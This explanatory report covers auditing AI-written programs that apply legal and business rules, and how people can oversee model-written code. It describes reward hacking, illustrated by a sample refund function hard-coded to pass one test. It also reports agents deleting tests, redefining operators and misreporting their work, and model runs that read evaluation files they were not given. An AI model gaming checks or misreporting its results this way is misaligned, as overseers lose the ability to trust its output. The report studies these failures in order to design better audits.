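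### 10,901 decisions about Korean companies

The largest test of these ideas on dated legal rules is LexTemporis, which Jinhyung Bae describes in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (November 2026). It concerns whether a listed Korean company was a small or medium enterprise (SME) when it filed its annual report. Companies state their status in the report, and that status affects their taxes and their access to public contracts and financing. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, one per company per year, from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023.

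Bae also wrote a program from the law. Its main test compares a company's average revenue over three years with a ceiling for its industry. A company that outgrows the ceiling keeps SME status for a three-year grace period, which it can use only once.

The revenue test replaced older tests of staff numbers and capital in January 2015. A transitional provision let companies that had been SMEs under the old tests keep that status until 31 March 2018. It is in the closing provisions of the amendment rather than the main text, so a programmer could easily miss it. Including it in Bae's program raised agreement with the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86%, depending on the year, to 89–90%. Using the wrong year's revenue ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years, only 3.5% of the company-size decisions changed.

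The same transitional provision says that the companies it protects don't qualify as SMEs under the grace period. This has two possible meanings:

- They can't use the grace period while the transitional provision protects them, but they get three more years when that protection ends.
- They can't use it at all, so a company that is still too large loses SME status in April 2018.

Bae's program followed the second reading. The two readings give different answers in 189 cases, and the companies' statements supported the second reading in 130 of them and the first in 59. These cases come from only 78 companies, many of which appear more than once. The statements mostly supported the second reading for 51 companies and the first for 26, and were evenly split for one.

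This result depended on accurate records. Bae used software to extract each company's status from its report, and the first version missed some sentences in which companies denied being SMEs. With those errors, the split was 104 to 113. Bae then checked the 189 cases by hand, and a second person checked them without seeing the labels. In 19 cases, the company had written only "not applicable", so it may still have been an SME. Without those cases, the split was still 111 to 59 in favour of Bae's reading.

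The wording of the reports also supports Bae's reading. Six companies stated when their status ended, and all six dates fit that reading. Nine companies' reports consistently fit the other reading, but eight of these companies had repeated the sentence they used while the transitional provision still protected them, and may never have considered the question. The statements show only how companies applied the provision, and Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles what it means.

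### Why the benefit of the right provisions shrank

Bae then asked models to write the program from different selections of the law. One selection, assembled by a retrieval tool, included the transitional provision while it was in force. Another contained only three main provisions, in the versions that applied on the relevant date. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model in the study.

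| What the model received | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller selection | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Three main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Lead of the fuller selection | 2.1 points | 0.6 points |

Some of this shrinkage was unavoidable. A company either is or isn't an SME, so when two programs disagree about a case, exactly one of them matches Bae's. When scored against the companies' statements, that program gains one case on the other if Bae's answer agrees with the statement and loses one if it doesn't. Bae's program agreed with the statements in a share *p* = 0.891 of cases. If the lead had been the same in cases where Bae's program agreed with the statements as in cases where it disagreed, it would have shrunk to 2*p* − 1 = 0.78 of its size, or about 1.6 points.

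The fuller selection's lead shrank further because it was uneven across cases. It was 1.5 points in the 89.1% of cases where Bae's program agreed with the statements, and 6.8 points in the other 10.9%. Weighted by their share of cases, the two groups contribute about 1.34 and 0.74 points, which add up to a lead of 2.1 points when measured against Bae's program. When the statements are the measure instead, the 0.74 points are subtracted because they come from cases where the program and the statements disagreed, which leaves a lead of 0.6 points.

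The fuller selection was therefore partly helping the model reproduce Bae's interpretation, including where it conflicted with the records. The conflicting cases also tend to be harder, but Bae found that difficulty did not fully explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, and the fuller selection's lead did not shrink for one of the four models, GPT-OSS 120B. In the comparison Bae had planned in advance, neither selection was better for all four models.

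Giving a model the right provisions can still make a large difference when it doesn't already know the rule. Among companies that the transitional provision protected in 2015, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 93.5% of the statements when the model had the fuller selection of provisions, and 34.8% when it had only the three main ones.

Bae had to discard the first round of model results because the models had run inside the project's folder. Of the 78 logs, 33 contained the names of evaluation data files that did not appear in the prompts. An auditor should keep the independent records where the model that writes or repairs the program can't read them.

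### Comparisons with official tax and benefit tools

Matching an official tool on a set of test cases doesn't show that either program is complete. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) wrote the French family-benefit rules in a programming language of the same name, designed for law. Their program gave the same results as the government's online simulator on the cases they compared. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read its source code, part of a project called OpenFisca. They found that it had left out the rule exempting families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap for family benefits. Presumably, none of the compared cases had involved such a family. OpenFisca's developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it.

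An organisation may also have official test cases. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes software that the French tax administration approved to start replacing its old system. The software passed all 476 usable cases among the administration's private tests for 2018, which lawyers had written, according to Bae's summary of later work.

For US tax, researchers can use the 51 returns with known answers in *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025). The returns come from the tests that Column Tax uses for its own tax software. Human experts created the tests, and conventional tax software verified them. Strict scoring requires every evaluated line to be exactly right, while lenient scoring allows an error of up to $5 per line.

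Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested current models on returns for the 2025 tax year. Models either filled in each return directly or wrote a program from the tax forms and instructions. The researchers also had models repair their programs, using returns from OpenTaxSolver, a separate tax program. These are the strict scores, with the better of two repair methods in the last column:

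| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | Program, first version | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

Judging from the percentages, the researchers appear to have scored direct answers and programs on different numbers of returns, so small differences between the columns mean little. But repaired programs were clearly more accurate than direct answers. Repair could also reduce accuracy, as when one method lowered the score of GPT-6's first program for the 2024 tax year from 100% to 86.3%.

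A program can score 100% and still have errors, because the 51 returns exercise only about 73% of the branches in the code (the alternative paths a program can take). Han and colleagues also picked 50 calculations at random from Claude Opus 5.5's code and compared them with reference code. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Opus was wrong in six of these, and the reference code was wrong in the seventh, where it used an amount of $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

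### How many cases to compare

Suppose the auditor compares 3,000 randomly chosen decisions with reliable records and finds no disagreement. If the program's true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases is a quick way to get this figure.

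A low overall error rate can hide a rule that the program always gets wrong. If a rule applies to 1 case in 10,000, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains no such case is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%.

| Random cases with no disagreement | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 rule is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

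The auditor should sample cases separately for each rule. If the program agrees with the records in all 300 cases checked for a rule, its error rate for that rule is probably no more than about 1%. If the records contain only ten cases for a rare rule, the auditor should check all ten and add invented cases whose answers the rule owner has confirmed. To estimate the overall error rate from these samples, the auditor has to weight each rule's error rate by how often the rule applies.

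The auditor must decide which rule each case falls under from the facts of the case, not from the program's output. If the program treats a faulty sale item as an ordinary one, its label will put the case in the wrong group. Cases near a boundary deserve extra attention. Bae's program agreed with 89.1% of the companies' statements overall, but with only 76.8% of those from companies whose revenue was within 20% of the ceiling.

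These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Three thousand returns from 100 customers would support a weaker conclusion, because returns from the same customer are often alike.

The overall agreement rate can also be misleading when most decisions go the same way. In a second part of the study, Bae used 7,845 decisions about whether German hospitals could perform certain procedures. Hospitals normally need a minimum number of cases to be approved. A program that approved every hospital would have matched 91.7% of the decisions but missed all 648 refusals. A program that applied the minimum to the latest yearly figures matched only 86.4% of the decisions but identified 86% of the refusals. The auditor should therefore report agreement separately for approvals and refusals.

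### Sorting the disagreements

A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. For each one, the auditor can take the following steps:

1. Confirm that both answers concern the same case, date and quantity. For 2021, for example, TAXSIM and Tax-Calculator used different definitions of a child tax credit, so their outputs differed without either being wrong.
2. Check that the program and the original decision-maker had the same facts. If not, correct the facts and run the program again.
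3. Apply the version of the rule in force on that date. If it allows only one answer, a program that gives another has a **code error**, and a record that shows another has a **record error**. Both can be wrong.
4. If the rule has more than one reasonable reading, or doesn't cover the case, classify it as an **unsettled rule** and take it to the rule owner.
5. If the rule leaves the decision to someone's judgement, check that the person had the authority and used it properly. If so, the difference is **lawful discretion**, and the program should ask a person instead of deciding.

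When the evidence needed to explain a difference is missing, the case should stay unresolved. If auditors blamed the record for every difference, the comparison could never find a fault in the program.

The first three examples below use the refund function shown earlier. The last assumes a later version that tries to identify faults from the customer's description.

| Return | Program | Clerk's record | Finding |
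|---|---|---|---|
| $50 shoes, day 30 | $40 in store credit | $50 in money | Code error, because R1 includes day 30 |
| $50 shoes, day 45 | $40 in store credit | $50 in money | Record error, if clerks may not waive R2 |
| $50 shoes, day 61 | Refused | $40 in store credit | Unsettled rule, because the policy stops at day 60 |
| Sale boots with a damaged heel, day 10 | Refused as ordinary wear | Accepted as faulty | Lawful discretion, if the clerk may judge faults |

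A US tax provision on home sales is unsettled because it depends partly on how long each spouse has owned and used the home but doesn't specify how to combine the two periods. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) compares a program written with a language model's help with a separately built one, using the shorter period, the longer period and the average. If both programs agree when they use the average, that doesn't show that the law requires it.

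The German hospital decisions include lawful discretion. Insurers could reject a hospital's forecast of its future cases only if they had "justified substantial doubts" about it. A person has to judge those doubts, even though a program can check the number of cases. Among hospitals below the minimum with no formal exception, the share that received permission rose from 34% for 2021 to 64% for 2022, after the rules allowed insurers to consider the pandemic.

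Bae's study of Korean companies shows that missing facts can cause much of the disagreement. Bae examined a sample of the cases where the program and the companies' statements differed. About 32% of the remaining disagreements seemed to involve rules about independence from larger business groups, which the program left out because it lacked ownership data. Another 27% were consistent with companies having used their grace period before the data began. Bae made these judgements without official certificates of the companies' status.

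Ideally, the person sorting the cases doesn't know which answer came from the program. The auditor should also examine some cases where the program and the record agree, since both may be wrong.

An auditor who changes the program to match some records needs other records to test the change. Bae chose the start date of the grace period after seeing which option fitted the companies' statements better. To check this choice, Bae split the companies in half, picked the better start date using one half and tested it on the other. That date agreed with 89.2% of the statements in the second half, compared with 86.8% for the alternative. The check would not have revealed a misunderstanding of the grace period shared by companies in both halves.

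## What people can oversee when models write, test and audit

The shop's managers can read four refund rules and a dozen example returns in a few minutes. Reading the program that applies the rules takes much longer, and a model can rewrite it several times a day. Some researchers conclude that people should check the rules and the disputed cases, and leave the code to machines. This is one kind of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that is too large or difficult for people to check directly.

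### The case for checking rules instead of code

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Models write code faster than people can read it carefully.
2. The rules are much shorter than the code, and they don't get longer when the code does.
3. People judge a short rule, or the decision in a particular case, more reliably than they judge code.
4. Machines can find the places where the code departs from the rules.

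Lahiri expects specifications to become the main link between what people want and what programs do, since many developers no longer read the code they accept. He would match the effort to the stakes, from a few tests where models are likely to disagree to full formal specifications where reliability matters most. He argues that one well-chosen property of a whole module can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions. For R4, such a property would be that the shop deducts shipping at most once per order.

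Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now do code review, the job of reading a colleague's change before it joins the project. He says people who review AI-written code tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and he cites research at Microsoft that found it rarely catches deep errors in logic. He would have an independent agent review most changes and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

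His paper reports no new experiment and bases its argument on other people's evidence. It makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception is large for business rules, because rule owners often haven't written down everything they want.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe how the work could be organised. A builder writes the program, a separate verifier gathers evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it. Before anyone writes code, that person approves a contract that lists what the verifier must show for each requirement. For R4, the contract might contain:

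| Part of the contract | Entry for R4 |
|---|---|
| Claims to show | The shop deducts $8 at most once per order, and deducts nothing if exactly $100 remains |
| Evidence required | The split-return property, cases with confirmed refunds, and a set of planted mistakes that the tests must catch |
| Open question | Does the deduction apply when the returned item is faulty? |

The verifier later reports each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. Sion and April haven't tested the contract, because in their experiment the verifier worked directly from the specification.

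### What the rules leave out

The second and third premises are weaker than they look. A list of rules may be incomplete, and the owner may not notice, because judging a written rule is easier than thinking of a missing one. TiCoder's questions would reveal a missing rule only if its candidate programs happened to differ from one another in how they handled the case that rule covers.

Some of what a business intends becomes clear only when people use the program. Suppose management approves R1 to R4 and every test case, and a customer who ordered two $60 jackets with free shipping then swaps one for a larger size. The program can't process exchanges, so it records a return and a new order. The return takes the first order below $100, and the customer gets back $52. The new jacket costs $60 plus $8 for shipping because it is now a separate order. The customer has paid $16 to change a size.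 Nobody at the shop decided to charge for this, and nobody would have noticed the problem by reading the four rules.

A benefits system like Colorado's can contain many hundreds of rules. An official who has to approve hundreds in an afternoon may do so as carelessly as Monperrus believes reviewers approve code.

Lahiri accepts some of these limits. He lists changes to existing programs among the unsolved problems, because the user's intent then includes everything that should stay the same. But these objections don't make reading the code a better option, since a reviewer who studied the refund function line by line would probably not have thought of exchanges either.

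### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The fourth premise depends on how much the checker's errors overlap with the writer's. Suppose a model that writes code misreads 10 of 100 rules. If a second model checks the work and misses one misreading in ten, independently of the first, an average of 1 misreading remains. If the checker instead shares 5 of the misreadings, it approves those 5 and misses one in ten of the other 5, so an average of 5.5 remain.

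| How often the checker misses a misreading it doesn't share | Left if it shares none | Left if it shares 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 5.05 |

Making the checker ten times as careful hardly helps in the last column. But if the owner confirms some test cases and those cases expose four of the five shared misreadings, the figure falls from 5.5 to 1.5.

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Engineers had proposed running several versions of critical software and using the majority answer. Some had also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any answer they agreed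 on. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same inputs.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 23 of the 27 then gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of a million further tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

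Knight and Leveson had improved the specification after an earlier experiment and didn't think its wording caused the shared faults. They cautioned that their result came from one small program. Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the exercise with coding agents. It gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of those programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Agents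 from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million. Voting removes the mistakes that one program makes alone and keeps those that two or more share. This matters for Monperrus's proposal in *The End of Code Review* to have several review agents agree before a change goes through. An auditor should investigate the disagreements instead of counting votes.

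In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest and smallest permitted values. In a refund policy, the edge cases are days like 30 and 31.

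Most of those twelve models were small or old, but better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors among models that grade work against written criteria, and the correlation persisted with each vendor's more capable models.

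*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether it helps to have another company's model check the work. One review by the model that wrote the work and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to exclude one set of records because its origin was uncertain.

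Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier that started afresh from the specification found more of them than the builder's own tests did, and a verifier from another company found no more than the first verifier. But the builder had read the specification correctly, and its tests had missed only some interactions between operations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about misreadings that two models share.

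Nobody seems to have measured how often current models share a misreading of a business rule, so the 5 in the example could be too high or too low. The missile and contest specifications were fairly precise, and a vague policy may well produce more shared misreadings. Using a different model is cheap enough to be worth trying, but the owner's confirmed cases and independent records are safer.

### Tests that a model has learned to pass

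Companies often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. The reward is the same whether the program follows the specification or only satisfies the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. A crude example for the refund program would be:

```python
def refund(item, days):
    if item.price_paid == 50 and days == 30:
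        return 50, "money"
    if days < 30:
        return item.price_paid, "money"
    return 0.80 * item.price_paid, "store credit"
```

This passes the test with $50 shoes on day 30. A customer who returns $60 shoes on the same day gets $48 in store credit.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the agent can see the test and keep editing. Suppose 80 of 100 programs apply R1 correctly. If hidden tests catch 18 of the 20 wrong ones, 80 of the 82 that pass are right. If agents can adjust the wrong programs until they pass, without correcting the rule, all 100 pass and the auditor learns nothing from the results about which are right. An agent's report that every test passes can therefore be true but uninformative. The study of coding sessions also found that agents misreport their own work.

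*SpecBench* (2026) measures this by keeping some tests hidden from the agent. The tasks are whole systems of 1,500 to 110,000 lines, from small file readers to operating-system kernels. According to Sion and April's summary, leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones that combined several features, and the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the code. Some programs had unfinished features, while others relied on memorised test inputs. Sion and April also cite ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents did this by deleting tests or redefining operators.

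*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing a hidden test doesn't prove a model cheated, because it may have made an honest mistake. The study counts a program as cheating if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. *SpecBench* reports that *Countdown-Code* also found that 1% cheating in an earlier stage of training was enough to cause severe reward hacking once later training rewarded passing tests. An auditor can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it is sensible to assume that visible tests have influenced the code.

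*SpecBench* cites a study, EvilGenie, in which models that read the code recognised gaming better than hidden tests did. A reader would notice `price_paid == 50` at once, while a hidden test would catch it only by using another price on day 30. It therefore makes sense to read the code as well as run hidden tests.

### Models that assist human reviewers

Many organisations have a model comment on a code change before or alongside a human reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. Code grew more in length and complexity after developers adopted an AI suggestion than after they adopted a human one. These percentages measure what developers accepted, so some rejected suggestions may have been right.

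More than 95% of the agents' review comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also asked what a change was for and how its author had tested it. Questions about purpose are the most likely to expose a misread rule. People also went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

False alarms take up some of the time a model is meant to save. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

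This may help to explain why, in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. The finding is only a correlation, and teams that were already struggling may have adopted such tools sooner. The developers found it more useful when their organisation gave them time for review, authors checked more before submitting a change, and reviewers concentrated on the most important concerns.

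### Agents that leave checking to each other

An organisation may also divide the work among several agents, with one for orders, one for refunds and one for payments. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager assigned parts of the job to eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the program couldn't meet both goals and the agents had to choose which to favour.

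Teams favoured the budget more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will perform.

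Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned parts. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. Across the five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The best results came when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Making one programmer responsible added 26 points on its own, and the document alone added 15. All the models were from Anthropic, and neither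 programming task involved applying a settled rule.

The result still suggests how a team could get R4 wrong. The refund agent may calculate each refund correctly from the order value it receives, while the order agent never updates that value after a return. Both parts pass their own tests, and the error appears only when someone returns two items, one after the other. One agent should therefore run complete returns through the whole program.

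The agent that leads the building team shouldn't also be the auditor. Sion and April argue that a verifier who repairs the code becomes a second builder, while the lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams succeeded partly because it could repair anything. An organisation can use both by putting a lead inside the team that builds the program and a verifier outside it who only reports failures.

### Dividing the work by harm

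How much people should check depends on how much harm a wrong decision would cause. The amount of money matters, as do the number of people affected, whether the organisation can correct the error later, and whether those people would notice it.

| Harm of a wrong decision | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to correct, such as rounding a refund the wrong way | A developer records the convention | Run the tests and release the change |
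| Costly or repeated, such as counting R1 from the wrong date | Management approves the reading and the boundary cases, and a named manager approves the release | Write hidden tests, search for counterexamples and compare decisions with past returns |
| Severe or hard to undo, such as ending a patient's Medicaid | The agency and its lawyers approve every exception, and specialists read the code that makes the decision | All of the above, plus proofs of the central rules where possible |

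In the last row, someone should also keep checking the program after its release. Colorado's eligibility workers saw the computer's answer first and tended to accept it. A caseworker could instead decide a sample of cases from the original facts before seeing the program's answers, then compare the two.

The owner doesn't need to approve code at any level. In the second and third rows, the owner does need to approve these things:

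- the settled reading of each rule, with its start date
- the expected result in the boundary cases and exceptions
- which decisions the program must leave to a person
- what the program does while a question remains open
- the release, after seeing what nobody has verified

### What to separate and what to keep

An organisation should hide the program from whoever writes the expected answers. It should also meet two conditions that Sion and April set: the builder's process must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and nobody should reward the verifier for letting a release through. A project manager with an imminent deadline has a reason to let the release through, and so is a bad choice to run the audit, whichever model does the work.

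When a hidden test fails, the builder should receive the failing case and the rule it breaks, but not the test's code or a suggested fix. An agent that learns about the $60 shoes on day 30 can still add another special case for them, so after each repair the verifier should rerun the old tests and try new prices.

The audit file should let someone else repeat the work. It needs the version of the rules, the owner's decisions, the exact version of the code, the names and dates of the models, their instructions, and all the results, including failures that the builder later fixed. It should also list what nobody checked, such as two clerks processing returns from one order at the same time. Sion and April advise against combining everything into a single trust score, because no research shows how to weigh a proof against a thousand passed tests or a model's opinion.

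### When to audit again

An audit applies to one version of the rules and one version of the program. Some changes require a complete new audit, but many require only part of one.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A rule or its reading | The owner approves new cases and a start date, and the auditor checks every part of the program that uses the rule |
| The program's code | All stored tests and proofs after every change, and a new audit of each rule whose calculation or data the change affects |
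| The model that writes the code | Nothing for code already in use, but new code gets the fullest checks until the auditor knows what mistakes the model makes |
| The model that audits | The trial on planted defects, then a sample of the points that the old model passed |
| A database, payment service or other outside system | Complete trial returns through the live connections |
| A complaint or a kind of case nobody foresaw | The owner decides the case, and the auditor searches past decisions for others like it |

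After a complete rewrite, the whole program needs a new audit even if it passes every old test, because those tests targeted mistakes that seemed likely in the old code. It also needs a full audit when many small changes have accumulated since anyone last looked at the whole program. Setting a fixed date for the next audit also helps, in case nobody notices a change.

The case of the customer who paid $16 to exchange a jacket for another size belongs in the last row. Management has to decide whether an exchange counts as a return, and the auditor then looks for all other customers who exchanged sizes.
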